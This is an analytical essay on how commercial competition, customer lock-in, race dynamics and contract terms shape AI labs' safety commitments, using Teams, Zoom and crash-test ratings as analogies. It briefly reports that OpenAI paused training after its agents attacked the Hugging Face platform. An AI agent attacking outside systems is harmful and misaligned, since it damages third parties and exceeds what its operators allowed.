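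Slack's July 2020 complaint to the European Commission led to the investigation that AP News' *Microsoft resolves European Union probe into Teams* (2025) describes. The Commission was concerned that Microsoft had abused a dominant position by tying Teams to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook since at least April 2019, as Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?* explains. Microsoft began selling suites without Teams in 2023, but the Commission considered its changes in 2023 and 2024 insufficient, according to National Technology News' *EU accepts Microsoft commitments to resolve Teams competition case*.

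In September 2025, the European Commission announced a settlement with Microsoft over Teams (*Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*). Microsoft must sell its Office suites without Teams at a reduced price and let customers with long-term licences switch to them. Microsoft (2025) had proposed minimum price differences between the suites with and without Teams. Microsoft also agreed to make rival products work better with its own and to let customers take their data out of Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on compatibility and data last ten (Law Society of Ireland, *Microsoft's Teams pledges satisfy EU commission*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025) reported that neither rivals nor customers had raised serious objections.

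None of this concerned safety, and neither product was clearly safer. The remedy matters to AI labs because a discount for declining the bundled product reduces the advantage a separate product has to offer. In the earlier example of a $15 bundled assistant that the buyer couldn't decline, a separate one had to offer another $17 of value per seat. A $15 discount for declining would reduce that to $2, while a $1 discount would reduce it only to $16.

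Whether such a rule does much good therefore depends on the size of the discount. Outside the formal commitments, Microsoft made one suite for frontline workers €1 a month cheaper per user without Teams. That would save a company with 1,000 such workers €12,000 a year, which is unlikely to pay for Slack. The commitments became binding more than five years after the complaint, and customers had spent those years building their meetings and files around Teams.

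### Zoom's 90 days

Unlike its competitors Microsoft and Google, Zoom had no office suite to bundle with its video calls. It still grew faster than almost any other business product in early 2020, because people found it easy to join a call. The FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, said Zoom had 10 million users in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020, but Zoom's figures counted meeting participants, so someone who attended three meetings in a day was counted three times.

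Strangers soon began breaking into Zoom lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. At the end of March, journalists reported that Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys, but did not provide it. Within about ten days, SpaceX, New York City's schools and Taiwan's government had told people to stop using Zoom.

Zoom reacted quickly, announcing on 1 April that it would add no new features for 90 days and would move its engineers to security and privacy. Days later, it turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. It strengthened its ordinary encryption by the end of May, and New York's schools allowed Zoom again that month. In October, Zoom announced a preview of true end-to-end encryption, according to mTelehealth's *Zoom lied to users about end-to-end encryption for years, FTC says*.

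The intrusions were obvious, and Zoom dealt with most of them within weeks, but its false claim about encryption had lasted since at least 2016. According to Alston & Bird (2020), Zoom repeated the claim to customers who asked about its security practices. A security questionnaire wouldn't have helped those customers, because Zoom was already answering their questions falsely. Most of them had no way to check the answers. PhoneArena's *Zoom lied about using end-to-end encryption and is lightly spanked* notes that 88% of Zoom's paying subscribers in July 2019 were businesses with ten or fewer employees.

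Zoom's punishment was mild. Its November settlement with the FTC required a comprehensive security programme but not end-to-end encryption. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that the FTC had not alleged any tangible harm to consumers, such as a data breach. By the time of the settlement, Zoom's share price had risen more than 400% that year, Good Morning America reported.

Zoom made security its priority while its business was growing very fast. Most of its users were new and could have moved to a competitor in an afternoon, so even a small number of bans was alarming. A school with no recordings, integrations or trained staff to lose is in much the same position as a consumer choosing a chatbot. The case supports the idea that companies fix safety problems fast when the failures are visible and customers can leave, though Zoom's managers may also have been embarrassed or afraid of regulators.

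Zoom's encryption plans also raised a conflict between protecting users and protecting outsiders. In June 2020, Zoom planned to offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, said Zoom wanted to help the police when people used free accounts for harmful purposes. After protests, Zoom extended the encryption to free users who verified their accounts. Customers and privacy campaigners had pushed for stronger protection of users, even though this protection made misuse harder to investigate. Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 involves the same conflict.

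### What crash ratings did to cars and sales

The best evidence on the effects of publishing comparable safety tests comes from cars. The US government began crash-testing new cars for consumers in the late 1970s and added star ratings in 1993, according to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. Carmakers fought the programme at first, but Consumer Federation of America (2019) says they dropped their opposition once cars with good results sold well.

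The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, began its own crash-test programme in 1995. In its original test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hit a barrier that overlapped 40% of the car's front. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) found that carmakers substantially redesigned far more models in 1995 than in the years before or after. Carmakers knew the tests were coming, so they probably started work before any buyer saw a result. Among models designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but after 1995 each year's designs tended to do better than the previous year's.

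In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Subaru dealers reported 14% higher sales of the Forester after a good crash test result, while Jeep dealers reported a 2% fall for the Patriot. The dealers' reports are weak evidence that the result raised sales, since the Forester may have been selling better for other reasons.

*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) separates the effect of a safety award on car sales from the effects of the car's safety and general quality. A car's Top Safety Pick award depends on its results in up to eight tests, and the institute changes the required results from year to year, so results that earn the award one year may not earn it the next. Duong and Scott compared sales while holding the test results constant, so that differences in award status came from the changing rules.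 Using Texas vehicle registrations from 2014 to 2019, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. A model with a typical market share of 0.6% would gain about 0.07 percentage points.

Part of that gain comes from advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote their awards, but the extra sales are still a premium for safety. Suppose that qualifying costs a carmaker $200 per car and it doesn't raise the price. Selling 11% more cars covers the cost if the carmaker was earning more than about $2,000 on each one before.

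Better ratings also seem to have saved lives. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimated that 48,352 more people would have died from 1999 to 2024 if the share of cars with good ratings had stayed at its initial level for each test. They were assessing their own institute's programme, and they didn't adjust for drivers' age or car weight. They tried to exclude the effects of federal rules on airbags and stability control, but those rules may still account for some of the improvement. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* attributed about a fifth of the fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011 to the safer designs that followed the tests.

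After the institute introduced a test for side impacts in 2003, it took until around 2012 for about 90% of rated vehicles to do well on it. A test loses its effect on sales once almost every car passes. In 2019, 98% of the vehicles in the government's programme got four or five stars, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019). The institute dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 for a similar reason, and because federal standards by then required nearly as much.

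Carmakers concentrated on what the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) measured. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes that involve only the front corner on the driver's side, and 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 did worst, with its structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. The institute began testing the passenger's side routinely in 2017.

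Carmakers had been less selective about which side they strengthened for the older 40% test. When the institute repeated that test on the passenger's side of two vehicles, including the RAV4, both did well. Countries that drive on the left run the same test on the other side of the car, so a company selling worldwide needed to strengthen both sides. AI labs might similarly train for the benchmarks that buyers see, which is a reason to have several testers who test different things.

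### When protecting the buyer endangers others

Crash ratings leave out a car's weight. A heavier car protects its own occupants better but does more damage to whatever it hits. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of a death in the other car by about 31% of the average risk, compared with 47% in an earlier estimate they cite.

A rating that included weight would tell buyers more about their own safety, but it would also encourage them to buy heavier cars. That would make everyone else less safe and give other buyers a reason to choose heavier cars too. Duong and Scott calculate that for every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road, buyers would respond by choosing cars 7 pounds heavier. They estimate the immediate cost to other people at up to $215 million in traffic deaths.

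That cost is only a rough guide. To convert weight into a rating, they had to estimate how much an award-winning car reduces the risk of death. Their figure was 0.18 percentage points, which is hard to believe because the average risk in their sample was only 0.11%. The conflict doesn't depend on the exact figures.

AI has a similar conflict when companies protect their data by running open-weight models themselves, because the lab then can't monitor them for misuse. A security score that rewarded this might steer buyers towards models that are safer for them but more dangerous for everyone else. The institute resolved its conflict by leaving weight out of its ratings. An AI rating could instead report misuse separately, though buyers might ignore that part.

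### How far the comparison goes

AI models change much faster than cars or operating systems. The last column of the table applies Copilot's pace, with a new lead model at least every 60 days, to the older cases.

| Case | From | To | Time | Changes of model in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Reports of false encryption claims, March 2020 | Preview of end-to-end encryption, October 2020 | 7 months | About 3 |
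| BlackBerry | First iPhone, June 2007 | Apple's tools for managing phones in bulk, June 2010 | 3 years | About 18 |
| Windows | Code Red, July 2001 | Service Pack 2, August 2004 | 3 years | About 19 |
| Teams | Slack's complaint, July 2020 | Binding commitments, September 2025 | 5 years | About 31 |
| Cars | Side-impact test, 2003 | About 90% of rated vehicles do well, 2012 | 9 years | About 55 |

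A carmaker that redesigns a car for a better rating can sell it for several years, while an AI lab may have only weeks to recover what it spent on safety, unless it can reuse the work in its next model. Testers also have less time, and a result for one model may be a poor guide to its successor, as the differences between Google's two Gemini models showed. But a lab can retrain a model or change a filter far faster than a carmaker can retool a factory, so a lab with a reason to fix a problem could do so as quickly as Zoom did.

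Companies can also mix AI suppliers more easily than they could mix operating systems. An insurer in 2001 would have struggled to run half its desktops on something other than Windows, but today it can split its AI work between labs. A safer lab can therefore win a customer's sensitive work without winning the rest, though this does little to prevent misuse.

Cars and AI differ most in the harms they can cause. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, according to IIHS, and deaths on that scale let researchers check whether cars with good ratings protect people. A catastrophe involving AI might happen once or never, so researchers could not check a model's safeguards against a record of past disasters.

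The worms are the closest example of harm to outsiders leading a seller to act. But they also harmed Microsoft's own customers, since a company with Code Red on its server had to repair the machine and could blame Microsoft for the cost. The insurer would face no such cost if its lab's model helped a stranger make a pathogen.

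## How competition changes what labs commit to

In 2002, Microsoft could move its Windows developers from their normal work to security with little risk that a rival would overtake it. AI labs have closer competitors. Bengio and colleagues worry that a lab that holds a model back for more tests will lose customers to one that doesn't. How much this weakens safety depends on how much the careful lab loses by delaying and how much of the harm from a careless release falls on the lab that released the model.

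### A race that rewards skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

After that, only the winner's safety matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

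A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. How much it values a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of safety. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

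*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With full enmity and μ at 2, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose only 0.4.

When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead limits how cautious it can be. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Its closest rival could then catch up only by abandoning all precautions, and winning that way would mean certain disaster.

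The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas, again with full enmity and μ at 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

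The race is also more dangerous when teams have more information than when they have none. This is a problem for AI because the benchmark scores that help buyers compare products also show each lab how close its rivals are. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every version of the model. With five fully informed teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 45%.

The model overstates the risk from ordinary competition because it assumes a race with a single finish line, where the losers have nothing to sell. Real labs keep releasing AI models, and the second-best one still earns money. The model also understates the risk because it assumes every team suffers fully from a disaster. A lab may suffer very little if its AI model helps a stranger attack someone else.

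### When the market rewards caution

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the economics of ordinary product safety. For the market to encourage safety, buyers must be able to judge it and a company must know how safe its own product is. The risk of lawsuits and stricter rules also encourages caution, especially in a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

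Several of these conditions may not hold for AI. Labs may misjudge their own models because neural networks are hard to interpret. Waiting to see which models fail is a bad plan for buyers if the first serious failure is irreversible. Bankruptcy also limits what a lab can lose, so a lab worth $100 billion loses no more from causing $1 trillion of damage than from causing $100 billion.

Competition weakens the reward further when being first is valuable. The first lab to sell a new kind of system can attract scarce researchers and create switching costs. Askell and two colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, admit that this advantage may be small. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that entering late is often better. If being first brings little advantage, labs have less reason to skip tests, so the three describe their paper as an analysis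 of the more pessimistic scenarios.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make these companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause, so the companies still compete but maintain a minimum level of safety.

In both a price war and a race to cut testing, the companies would all be better off if they held back together. But customers gain from a price war, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. When labs cut testing, customers and outsiders lose along with the labs.

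### Two labs deciding whether to test

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the role of lock-in. Two labs each start with customers worth 50. Each is about to release a model, and testing it first costs 5. Every untested release costs each lab 10, because accidents damage trust in the whole industry. If only one lab tests, it releases later and loses some customers to the other.

| | Lone tester loses 15 | Lone tester loses 3 |
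|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 45 each | 45 each |
| Only one tests | Tester 20, rival 55 | Tester 32, rival 43 |
| Neither tests | 30 each | 30 each |

For example, if only one lab tests, it ends up with 20, which is its original 50 minus 15 for lost customers, 5 for testing and 10 for the rival's untested release.

When a delay costs a lab 15, skipping the tests earns it 10 more whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore skip and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both tested. When a delay costs only 3, testing earns a lab 2 more whatever its rival does, so both test without any agreement.

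In general, a lab tests if the cost of testing plus the value of the customers it would lose is less than the 10 it would lose from its own untested release. If testing costs 5, the lab tests only if it would lose less than 5 in customers.

Integration affects how many customers can leave. Suppose a lab has 50 customers, and 30% of those who are free to move leave if it is late. If all 50 are free, the lab loses 15. If 40 are tied to its model by their workflows, it loses only 3, few enough that it can still test. In this game, lock-in protects testing as long as no more than about a third of the customers are free to move.

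Competition for new customers has the opposite effect. These customers aren't tied to a supplier yet, and because of switching costs, whichever lab signs them up will probably keep them. The same switching costs that make a careful lab's existing customers patient therefore increase its loss from reaching new customers late. If the three customers that a late lab loses would each have stayed for a second round, its loss is 6 instead of 3. That is above the limit of 5, so both labs skip the tests.

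Lock-in doesn't give a lab a reason to run tests that don't serve its own interests. The 10 in the game counts only harm that the labs themselves suffer. If a model helps someone make a weapon and nobody traces it to the lab, the lab might lose nothing. It would then skip a test that costs 5, even if none of its customers could leave.

So far, neither lab needs to guess what the other will do, since the best choice is the same either way. Askell and colleagues consider a wider range of games in which expectations matter. A lab should cooperate, they write, if

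*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *p* is the chance that its rival cooperates. The lab gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when labs trust each other more, when *a* or *b* rises, or when *c* or *d* falls.

Suppose journalists embarrass any lab that skips tests its rival ran, which lowers that lab's payoff by 12. In the version where a delay loses a lab 15 customers, the payoff from being the only lab to skip falls from 55 to 43. Each lab now does best by matching its rival's choice to test or skip, and it will test only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too. A credible public commitment could provide that confidence, which is one commercial reason for a lab to publish a safety framework.

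Repeated rounds also give labs a reason to keep testing. If a delay lowers a lab's payoff by 15 and there is no embarrassment, a lab that skips testing once gains 10. If its rival then stops testing for good, the lab loses 15 in every later round. Skipping is worthwhile only if the lab values each round less than 40% as much as the one before. Labs release models often, so they have many chances to respond to each other. But Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress makes the situation more like a single round, because a lab that expects a decisive lead has little to fear from retaliation.

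### What labs have promised about rivals

In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if the project shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence) first.

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as those useful for biological and chemical weapons. When OpenAI announced the new version in April 2025, it said that it "may adjust our requirements" if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

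Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but once one dangerous model is public, a lab could argue that a second adds little risk, and each later lab could argue the same. But a rival that knows OpenAI will respond has less to gain from cutting its own safeguards, much as in the repeated game. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to adapt to a changed situation, not as a threat.

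Anthropic went further in February 2026. Earlier versions of its safety framework had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other labs did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the more ambitious set unilaterally.

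The gap between the two lists depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it recommends that labs be able to stop even the most powerful states from causing catastrophe with a stolen model. Its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and systematic tests of the model's behaviour, but Anthropic does not guarantee that these will be enough.

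Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic had introduced safeguards against weapons in May 2025 and, by its own account, could afford them. It was therefore responding mostly to burdens it expected,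 not to losses it had already suffered from being careful.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The table adds OpenAI's two promises.

| Lab and year | Situation | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, under conditions |
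| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

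The promise to delay while in the lead closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a fully informed race, in which the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is. The promise to match careful competitors resembles the game in which a lab tests only if it trusts its rival.

Neither covers the case that worries people most, a close race in which one lab is careless, and the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in that case. It becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor has an independent 80% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six.

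Anthropic did make it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other labs' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve it. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether a competitor's measures are strong and whether its own lead is significant.

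By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these changes restored an unconditional promise to pause.

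### Where the pressure comes from

A lab can face pressure from customers who want a product sooner, investors who want growth, rivals whose research is advancing, and governments. If customers are the main source, better-informed buyers could relieve the pressure. But if labs mostly fear a rival's research, they might keep racing even if every insurer and bank put safety first.

Both labs name rival developers as the most direct pressure. OpenAI's clause depends on what another lab releases, and Anthropic's depends on what other labs can build and how carefully they build it. A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a simple version of the reasoning. A lab that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI first, but only 60% if someone else does, will consider stopping alone a bad bet. This calculation doesn't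 include customers. It is also convenient for any lab that trusts itself more than its rivals, as every lab probably does.

Employees at several labs have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and presumably think their own lab would find it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, as saying that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic supported the petition and that Amodei and several of the company's co-founders signed it.

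Governments can weaken safety standards or help maintain them. Anthropic complained in February that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. But OpenAI has published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU.

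Customers get much less attention. In its policy, Anthropic says that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but doesn't specify whose demands it means. Amodei has been more direct in his own essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

Neither the policy nor the announcement cites buyers' preference for cheap or well-integrated assistants as a cause. This is weak evidence that the preference doesn't matter, because a company would rather say it fears reckless rivals than lost sales. The two fears are also connected, since customer revenue pays for the computing power that keeps a lab near the frontier. Still, it is an inference that competition over office software weakens safety commitments. The labs' own explanations support the broader claim that rivalry between labs makes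 unilateral promises hard to keep.

Neither lab mentions investors when explaining these clauses. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its share price offers a small clue about how investors react to a delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, when Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. But they had already risen more than 10% before the news, from below $83 the week before. Investors may also have thought that the delay was too short to matter, or that the rules Amodei proposed would burden Anthropic's competitors more.

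### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

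Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the announcement of the delay as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. The announcement also tests the claim that labs do only what their rivals do. Amodei's description of the race doesn't suggest a comfortable lead, and he didn't claim that every competitor had strong safeguards. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than its appendix required.

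The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, used its own model to estimate how much the delay to Anthropic's training run postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

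Amodei also announced that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this experiment to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more of the research. It would then postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

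These forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself, but they agree that the steps gain days or weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

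The commercial cost may be small too. Copilot gets a new lead model at least every 60 days, so a lab that is six weeks late might miss one turn as Microsoft's preferred supplier, or none. In the two-lab game, that loss would be closer to 3 than to 15. The delay could then be in Anthropic's own interest if better security prevented an expensive theft of its model.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay changed anything. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could let them check claims like this one.

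OpenAI has also paused training, but in response to an incident. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had forced the company to stop. A pause after an incident shows that a lab will accept some delay once it has a visible problem, but it is weaker evidence that the lab would accept delay to prevent one.

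The most informative case would be a lab that keeps a finished model off the market for safety reasons and visibly loses sales, and neither case fits that description yet. Anthropic hadn't trained its model when it announced the delay, so any lost sales will come later and will be hard to separate from the effect of rivals' releases in the meantime.

### Whether careful labs pull others up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that competition can also improve safety and describes three ways this "race to the top" could work. Labs can adopt safety techniques that a competitor has published. Responsible practices attract talented people, so other labs copy them to compete for staff. And published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

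The second mechanism is recruitment, which doesn't require customers to care about strangers. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If researchers are scarce enough, the preferences of a few hundred could influence a lab more than those of thousands of companies buying seats.

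The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The mechanism could also work in reverse, if the best researchers prefer the lab with the most computing power or the fewest restrictions.

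Copied practices are better evidence because outsiders can check them. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies later introduced filters similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then began to require or expect published frameworks like these.

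Dubach objected that pressure from regulators could explain the similarity. The earliest frameworks came before the laws, which weakens this objection in their case, but labs may have hoped that voluntary rules would prevent stricter ones. Labs may also have reached similar conclusions because they were worried about the same dangers. The filters are somewhat stronger evidence than the frameworks because they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate requests, while a framework mostly just takes time to write.

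Even if copying explains all of this, a lab can copy a competitor's exceptions as easily as its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have clauses that account for careless rivals. A third lab that wanted to make its promises conditional could cite either clause as good practice.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". The labs' poor grades for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index support that view. Anthropic influences other labs most when it leads, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the leading lab's practices are good enough. Amodei replies in part that a lab in second place can also set an example, though with less influence, but this weakens the case for trying to lead.

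Askell and colleagues' examples from older industries suggest that shared standards are more likely to last when a government can enforce them. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties, so companies that follow the rules worry less that a competitor will ignore them.

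AI labs may also need the government's support to coordinate with each other. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without it.

The practices that have spread so far are mainly ones a lab can adopt without slowing down. A delay is harder to copy because it gives competitors time to catch up. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run in the next few months without an incident or legal order forcing it, that would be much better evidence for a race to the top than another published framework.

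## Ways to put a price on safety

A six-week delay costs Anthropic money, but most of the people who might benefit from it will never be Anthropic's customers. Contracts, insurance, purchasing rules and laws can reduce this mismatch by making someone pay when a model fails. How much they help depends on which harms they cover and how much of the cost the lab pays.

### What the standard contracts cover

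The simplest way would be for a lab to compensate customers whenever its model failed them. Labs promise this for one kind of harm, claims that the assistant infringed someone's intellectual property. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, if a publisher sues a paying customer because Claude's output copied a book, Anthropic defends the customer and pays what the court awards, a promise called an indemnity. OpenAI's *Service terms* offer much the same to enterprise customers, and Google covers claims about Gemini's training data as well as its output.

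The customer bears most other losses. Anthropic provides Claude "as is", does not promise that its answers are accurate, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Apart from indemnities, it caps its liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI set a similar cap but warranted that its services would broadly match their documentation. It also let customers claim indirect losses if it broke its security commitments, but the cap still applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent.

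| Harm | What the standard terms give the customer |
|---|---|
| A publisher sues over text the assistant wrote | The supplier defends the customer and pays, if the customer met the conditions |
| The assistant invents a figure | No specific remedy, since the customer is responsible for checking |
| A security failure at the lab exposes files | At most 12 months' fees from Anthropic, or from OpenAI in most cases |
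| An agent damages another company's system | OpenAI and Google hold the customer responsible |
| A stranger uses the model to plan an attack | Nothing, because the customer has no claim |

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 staff pays a lab $500,000 a year, with $240,000 for seats and $260,000 for coding. If the assistant leaks medical records and causes a $5 million loss, the insurer can recover at most a tenth of it, and only by showing that the lab broke the contract. Even if the lab always paid the maximum, a 2% yearly chance of such a leak would cost the lab an average of $10,000 a year. Halving that chance would save the lab $5,000 a year, or 42 cents per seat per month, but would cut the total expected loss by $50,000 a year.

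The terms are stricter about agents. Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for anything an agent does, even an agent that Google built. It also defines an agent's actions as separate from generated output, so its indemnity for output doesn't cover them. OpenAI makes customers responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf. These terms give customers a good reason to supervise their agents, but give labs little reason to build agents that need less supervision, unless such agents sell better.

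Integration can weaken even the copyright protection. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude's output with other companies' technology or content, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. If the insurer's claims system merged a generated paragraph with a letter template and a database record, its lawyers would have to argue about which part caused the infringement. The only foundation models on Google's list of covered cloud services are its own, so a customer can't assume that the indemnity applies when a router sends a request to another lab's model. Customers who want the newest features may have the least protection, because Google offers no indemnity for preview products and limits its liability for them to at most $25,000.

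### Why copyright got a guarantee

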